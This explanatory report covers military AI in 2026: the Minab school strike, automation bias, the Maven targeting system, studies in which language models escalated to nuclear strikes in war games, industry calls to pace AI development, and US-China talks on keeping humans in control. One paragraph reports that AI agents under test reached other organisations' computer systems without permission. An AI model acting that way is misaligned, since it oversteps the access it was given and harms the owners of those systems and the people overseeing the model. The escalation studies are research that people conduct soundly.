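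An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation in April, but the Pentagon had not published the findings by 26 November. The Associated Press (2026) found that four months after the strike the government had still not directly accepted blame. According to Cohen's sources, nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review by early July, and Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. But officers still choosing targets could not learn from the interviews. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force the Pentagon to release the report.

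A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both the strike and an attack in Lamerd that killed 22 people were war crimes. No source connects the Lamerd attack to an AI error.

### Patriot and automation bias

Soldiers trusted automated systems too much long before Maven. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April the Patriot system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

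The British inquiry into the Tornado found that Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Automation was one of several causes, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had also failed. Patriot also protected troops, and the US Army credits it with destroying nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war.

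In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in a region with up to 60 Patriot units. With so many encounters, even a tiny chance of error was likely to kill someone. Similarly, at any given error rate, a faster campaign that strikes more targets makes more mistakes. At a hypothetical rate of one wrong target in 1,000, a campaign against 13,000 targets hits 13 wrong places, while a slower one against 1,300 hits one or two. AI that makes each strike somewhat safer can still lead to more civilian deaths if it lets commanders order many more strikes.

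Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then saw advice from a human analyst and others from an AI, and they could change their answers. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and describing the adviser as highly competent also affected the results.

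The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, so the results don't show how often a trained targeting officer would make this mistake. They do suggest that a short course could make cautious beginners overconfident, which would be a problem for any army that introduces AI as quickly as the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models handle escalation by letting them play governments in a crisis.

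In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, in war games. Each model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict. In games that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. A few games ended in nuclear attacks, mostly with a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through safety training. These models are now several generations old.

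Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games about disputed borders, scarce resources and the survival of a regime. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, though an all-out nuclear exchange was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when a game had a deadline.

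The results may not apply to real command decisions, because the models had no advisers or voters and no lives were at stake. The rules gave them nuclear weapons, and their training text includes many novels and strategy papers in which crises go wrong. The United States does not propose to let a chatbot decide on nuclear war. Humans also escalate in games, sometimes out of curiosity, so a rate of 95 per cent means little without results from people playing the same game.

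Max Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison in 2024 by giving 214 national security experts and OpenAI models an imaginary US-China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on many broad choices but differed on particular actions, including how much violence was appropriate. The players simulated by the models also behaved much the same whether the researchers described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. That result should worry a staff that uses a model to imagine how Chinese leaders would react. None of these studies measured the most likely danger, which is that a model's suggestions change what a human commander decides. An experiment could test this by giving the same crisis to experienced staffs with and without a model's advice.

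### The comparison with human decisions

Stanley argues that people and machines both make mistakes and that the best protection is for each to check the other. Stanley thinks the proper standard for military AI is what people would have done without it. In 1988, without modern AI, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In Minab, a person missed evidence of a school that a computer might have found by comparing images or running a simple internet search. Palantir's new tools have reportedly identified anomalies in other targets.

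AI can also protect troops. A staff that finds a missile launcher an hour sooner may destroy it before it fires, and American officials say Maven's speed helped keep Iranian forces from recovering between strikes. This is the strongest argument in defence of military AI, since AI would be saving lives as well as time, but it is hard to check because nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks Maven prevented.

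The public evidence on accuracy is less favourable. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven may have improved since, and the Pentagon has not released the more important figure, which is the accuracy of analysts and Maven working together. In Somalia, civilian harm rose after American forces began using an early version of Maven, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI did not necessarily cause the rise, because the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and ordered many more of them at about the time Maven began.

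The Pentagon could settle much of this with data it probably already has. For every strike, it would need to record whether the target came from Maven or an older list, how old the intelligence was, how long a person reviewed it and what investigators later found at the site. Comparing similar strikes with and without AI would then show whether AI reduced errors. The share of proposals that reviewers rejected would also help, but a very low share could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking. In exercises, testers could slip known schools and hospitals into the target list and count how many the reviewers catch.

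Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine makes a decision matters less than whether anyone checks it afterwards. He added that armed forces don't get AI tools that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

### From Iran to China

As far as is publicly known, Iran had no system comparable to Maven. The war therefore shows what AI adds against an enemy without it, but not what a lead of a few months adds against an enemy that also has it. American analysts had also spent years studying many of the Iranian targets, which were fixed sites.

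Maven depends on satellites, data links and large computers, which Chinese forces could jam, hack or bomb. They could also use decoys and camouflage against it. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, according to the Pentagon's data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the enemy hides them. In 2021, an experimental American targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time but rated its own confidence at 90 per cent, because its developers had trained it on the wrong data.

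On 1 March, an undetected Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. China has many more missiles than Iran, and in a war it could destroy some of the headquarters where people review targets. American units would then have to choose between waiting for a reviewer they can't reach and letting the software decide more on its own.

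Speed would matter more against China than it did in Minab, because ships and mobile launchers move and an hour's delay can mean losing the target. That is a good reason to speed up analysis and to test it beforehand against jamming and decoys. But mistakes would also be more dangerous. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a satellite image of the launcher doesn't show which. Even if an AI identified the launcher correctly, American forces could unintentionally destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent by striking it.

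The two countries have already been through a smaller error of this kind, in May 1999, when an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The strike happened partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Many people in China never believed it was an accident, even though the two countries were at peace and Washington had weeks to explain.

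## July to December 2026: calls to slow down and talks with China

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that American developers were testing reached other organisations' computer systems without permission. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, and several of its projects give similar agents military work. If a developer can't predict how its agents will behave in its own test environment, 30 days is very little time to find out how they will behave on a military network. These faults appeared during tests, before any army depended on the systems. An advocate of speed could cite this in defence of faster adoption, but it is a reason to keep the tests.

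Afterwards Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that this is hard for companies because none wants to slow down alone. Governments have the same difficulty. If the response premise is false, and American speed provokes Chinese speed, both countries might gain by going slower, but each would still need some assurance that the other was doing the same.

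### The letter and the essay

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, including technical tools and rules. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei signed it. According to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. Many of the most senior researchers signed.

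Amodei went further on 12 September. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

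| | The letter, 28 July | Amodei's essay, 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| China | Not named. The signatories wrote that each company "and country" is under pressure not to slow down alone | Governments should seek coordination with authoritarian states "to the extent this is possible" |
| Verification | Not named. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" for pacing | Evaluators would check companies; checking other countries poses "challenges" |
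| Keeping a lead | No position | Coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI" |

The letter did not mention China, which probably helped it attract signatures, because people who disagree about China could all sign. Some signatories were more specific in their own statements. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, wrote that the world needs the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination".

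Amodei's position on China is much more definite. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants any slowdown to leave China no chance of overtaking, and he supports limits on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. Amodei (2026) repeated this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking the United States to seek safety cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He also called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

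China has little reason to accept those terms. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and use that threat to encourage a mutual deal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The editorial shows how a proposal for restraint can look hostile when it comes with chip controls, though a state newspaper's editorial is not a negotiating position.

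Other critics think the proposal fails even without considering China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make any agreed speed limit hard to define. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that by racing, Anthropic pushes other companies to race. If that objection is right, the response premise fails among American companies too.

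Anthropic's delay of its next model suggests that a leader can slow down a little and stay ahead, if the company has judged its lead over China correctly. It doesn't show that China would slow down in return.

### "Brakes", guardrails and a voluntary accord

President Trump refused to slow down, saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, has given the usual reason, that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him but argues that China keeps up only with American help. On that view, if Washington slowed down, it could slow China down too by cutting off that help.

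Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the starkest warnings. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In a later interview with the website Breitbart, he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (quoted by Svab in *The Epoch Times*).

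Taken literally, Bessent's remark means that the loss from falling behind is unlimited. Any safeguard that delays work by a day then becomes unjustifiable, whatever it prevents, without any need for estimates. But people who fear losing control of AI can call that loss unlimited too, and the two claims cancel out. Most of the ten defence and cybersecurity experts whom Svab consulted thought the situation was not quite so apocalyptic, though they did not want to play it down.

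Three days after Trump's remark about brakes, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

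The accord could help the Pentagon indirectly, because an outside auditor might find a fault in a model before a military customer does. It is not reported to limit how the armed forces use AI. The next day, 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

The United States and China have put one limit on military AI in writing. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement required little of either government, because the United States already had such a policy and neither is known to have wanted a machine that could start a nuclear war. It included no way to verify compliance, as NSCAI had expected when it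 proposed similar declarations in 2021.

Talks under Trump began with his visit to Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published the optimistic view that the visit had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would deliver.

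When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei welcomed this as a hotline. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes only an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, with its scope and operation still unclear two months later.

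Around 11 November Bessent announced the launch of an AI dialogue with China. He leads it for the United States and had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set it up, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Mint also reports that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on renting out chips, which the government published days later. The Treasury was therefore asking Beijing to share information about dangerous AI while also cutting Chinese laboratories off from computing power. Trump and Xi still met for about an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen.

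A channel for discussing incidents could be useful even between rivals. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know quickly whether an American agency had sent it or a company had lost control of it. But the two countries have a poor record with hotlines. They set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998, yet when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade a year later, Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for a week. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

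### What each side said about Shenzhen

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, gives Bessent's remarks at greater length, and Rediff (2026) includes both his remarks and the version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

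| Speaker | Words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision |
| Bessent, in the same sentence | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only |
| Bessent, later in the interview | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of a major operation |
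| Trump, at a press conference the same day | "joint guardrails" | Not specified |
| Xi, as Xinhua reports him | "ensure that AI remains under human control" | AI in general |

Bessent's three versions do not mean the same thing. The first would forbid ships' guns from firing automatically at incoming missiles, which many navies rely on because a human would be too slow. The last would allow software to choose every target in a campaign that a president had ordered.

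The Chinese wording differs in three places. It uses "AI" instead of "military decisions", so the sentence could refer to chatbots or power stations as well as weapons. "Control" is stronger than "involved", since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Most importantly, Xinhua reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work on this together, while Bessent reports that they had already agreed. Both accounts could be accurate if, for example, Trump raised military decisions in conversation and Xi did not object.

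As far as is known, Beijing has not publicly contradicted Bessent. But it was willing to publish a specific sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024, so its general wording in 2026 is some evidence that it did not regard the military point as settled. The Americans also had chances to put the point in writing. On the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point declaration. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists the points, which did not include military AI: nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

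Trump expressed both parts of the American position within minutes, announcing the guardrails and then telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent sees no conflict, because he treats the race and the military limit as "two very different" matters. That is reasonable in principle, since two countries can compete over the quality of their AI and still both refuse to let it start a war. But the two matters are harder to keep separate if one country believes that faster decisions win battles. The PLA hopes AI will give it that advantage, and Hegseth's strategy is based on the same belief.

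### What the commitment would need

The two governments would first have to define a major military action. If the whole air campaign against Iran counts as one action, a single order from the president satisfies the promise, but if each strike counts, the promise covers every target list. Size is also a poor guide to danger, because one missile that hits a Chinese nuclear launcher could matter more than 1,000 that hit warehouses. A list would be clearer than the word "major", and might include attacks on nuclear forces, the satellites that warn of nuclear attack, and national command posts.

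The word "involved" is at least as difficult. An officer who approves 60 proposed targets in an hour has a minute for each. People took part at every stage before American missiles hit the school in Minab, and none of them stopped the strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A useful definition would state what the person must see, how long they have to decide, and whether they can refuse without giving a reason.

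The two countries also define "autonomous" differently. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that picks its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can stop it. China has told the United Nations that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if, among other conditions, no human can stop it once it has started. A drone swarm that picks its own targets but can be recalled by an operator would therefore meet the American definition but not the Chinese one. The two governments could sign the same text and still disagree about which weapons it covers.

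Verifying compliance is the hardest part. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot tell from a drone's exterior whether it needs an operator's approval to act, and a software update can remove that requirement within hours. Reading the code would not solve the problem, because the owner could replace it after the inspectors left. States would also refuse to show their code, as NSCAI had argued.

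Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each time a weapon attacks, its owner would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered, and when. A computer would generate a short code from the record, and any change to the record would produce a different code. The owner would give only the code to an international body. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the code. The owner would not have to reveal anything else.

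This method could show that someone gave an order and that nobody changed the record afterwards, but not that the person had thought about the order. A state could also run some weapons without keeping records, and in a large war nobody would have time to investigate. The method seems best suited to a few grave incidents in peacetime, when a misunderstanding might still be corrected.

### The case against a deal, and the case for one

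Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, interviewed arms-control negotiators and concluded that there will be no US-China treaty on AI as things stand. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris gives two reasons. A treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to negotiate only after an AI accident that kills many people. Suspicion is another obstacle. Svab's newspaper cites unnamed insiders who say Beijing believes American safety proposals are a way of finding out what Chinese AI can do. This is weak evidence, because the sources are anonymous and the newspaper strongly opposes the Chinese government, but the fear is plausible, since any inspection would reveal something about China's AI.

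Much in the history of arms control supports the sceptics. Treaties worked best for things that inspectors or satellites could count. The American-Soviet agreements of 1972 limited missile launchers that each side could photograph from space. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let each country station inspectors beside one of the other's missile factories. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

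The nuclear talks of 2026 also suggest how a weaker power may respond to limits on AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February, and Washington wants China to join any replacement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Salib expects China to reason the same way about AI, since a freeze would also keep it in its present, weaker position.

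Supporters answer that rivals can make an agreement without trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes shared warning signs and brakes that each side could enforce. In her view, restraint makes sense only if each country is confident enough that the other is also holding back.

The payoffs that Katzke and Futerman used to illustrate a trust dilemma give a rough idea of how much confidence is enough. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps its word, then

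value of holding back = 10*p*, and value of racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*).

Holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so even poor verification would be enough. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2, a state gains by cheating when its rival doesn't notice. But suppose the rival has a chance *q* of noticing in time to race too, which would leave the cheat with 1. Cheating is then worth 12(1 − *q*) + *q* on average, which is less than the 10 from keeping the deal when *q* is above two in 11, or about 18 per cent.

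These numbers are invented, and deterring a state with more to gain from cheating would take a much higher chance of detection. Still, the example shows that verification doesn't have to be perfect. The sceptics' best reply is that the chance of detecting cheating in software may be close to zero. This objection is much stronger against a rule about what happens inside a targeting system than against a limit on training large models, because training requires data centres that outsiders can find by their size and electricity use.

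Some agreements have also worked without limiting weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding or pointing guns at each other, and their admirals met every year to discuss violations. The agreement needed no Senate vote. Sailors could see when the other side broke the rules, which made the agreement easier to keep. A similar agreement for AI might require uncrewed aircraft to stay at least a set distance from the other country's crewed ships, whatever software the aircraft were running.

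Two proposals would prepare for stricter limits in the meantime. IFP, the think tank that forecast how much computing power China would rent, recommends using the new dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and develop ways to verify them. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that the UN General Assembly run a similar process, drawing on arms control between rivals, because a group of democracies cannot govern a risk that extends beyond them.

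A commitment to human involvement might also disadvantage one military more than the other. The PLA doubts many of its own commanders, so it may have more to gain from letting software decide, in which case Beijing would give up more than Washington by making the same commitment. American forces might lose more in other conditions, for instance if Chinese jamming cut their drones off from distant operators. Each side can therefore find reasons to think the bargain unfair.

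The United States could also bind itself by law without waiting for China. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed. Although a law would not restrain the PLA, it would last longer than a remark on television, and Congress could ask officials whether they were obeying it.

### Votes at the United Nations and signatures at summits

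In most of these forums, both governments have either moved away from commitments or never made them. The table leaves out the 2023 American declaration, which China has not endorsed.

| Date | Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First summit on responsible military AI, The Hague | Endorsed the call to action | Endorsed it |
| September 2024 | Second summit, Seoul | Endorsed the blueprint for action | Did not |
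| November 2025 | UN committee vote on autonomous weapons | Voted against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | Third summit, A Coruña, Spain | Did not endorse the declaration | Did not |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the declaration, Reuters reported. It was not legally binding, and its principles included human responsibility for weapons that use AI. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but were unwilling to accept them if their adversaries did not.

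In November 2025 a UN committee voted 156 to five for a resolution urging states to finish work on the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it. This was a change of position for the United States, which had supported earlier resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024. China abstained, which left it free to support or oppose an agreement later. In September 2026 the news agency IANS reported that the United States and Russia had weakened the safeguards under discussion in the UN talks. Those talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

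António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In November he called them politically unacceptable and said states must ban them, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026). US opposition to the treaty is consistent with Bessent's account of Shenzhen only if "major military actions" excludes most of what autonomous weapons do.

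### The meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. No written version of the Shenzhen understanding appears to have been published by 4 December.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key test of the summits is whether officials can turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. For the incident channel, officials would have to name the offices that will answer, the kinds of incident they must report and how quickly they must report them. The first step on human involvement is smaller, since the Lima statement needed only one sentence and no inspectors. If Trump and Xi did agree on something similar in Shenzhen, their officials could publish it in Miami.
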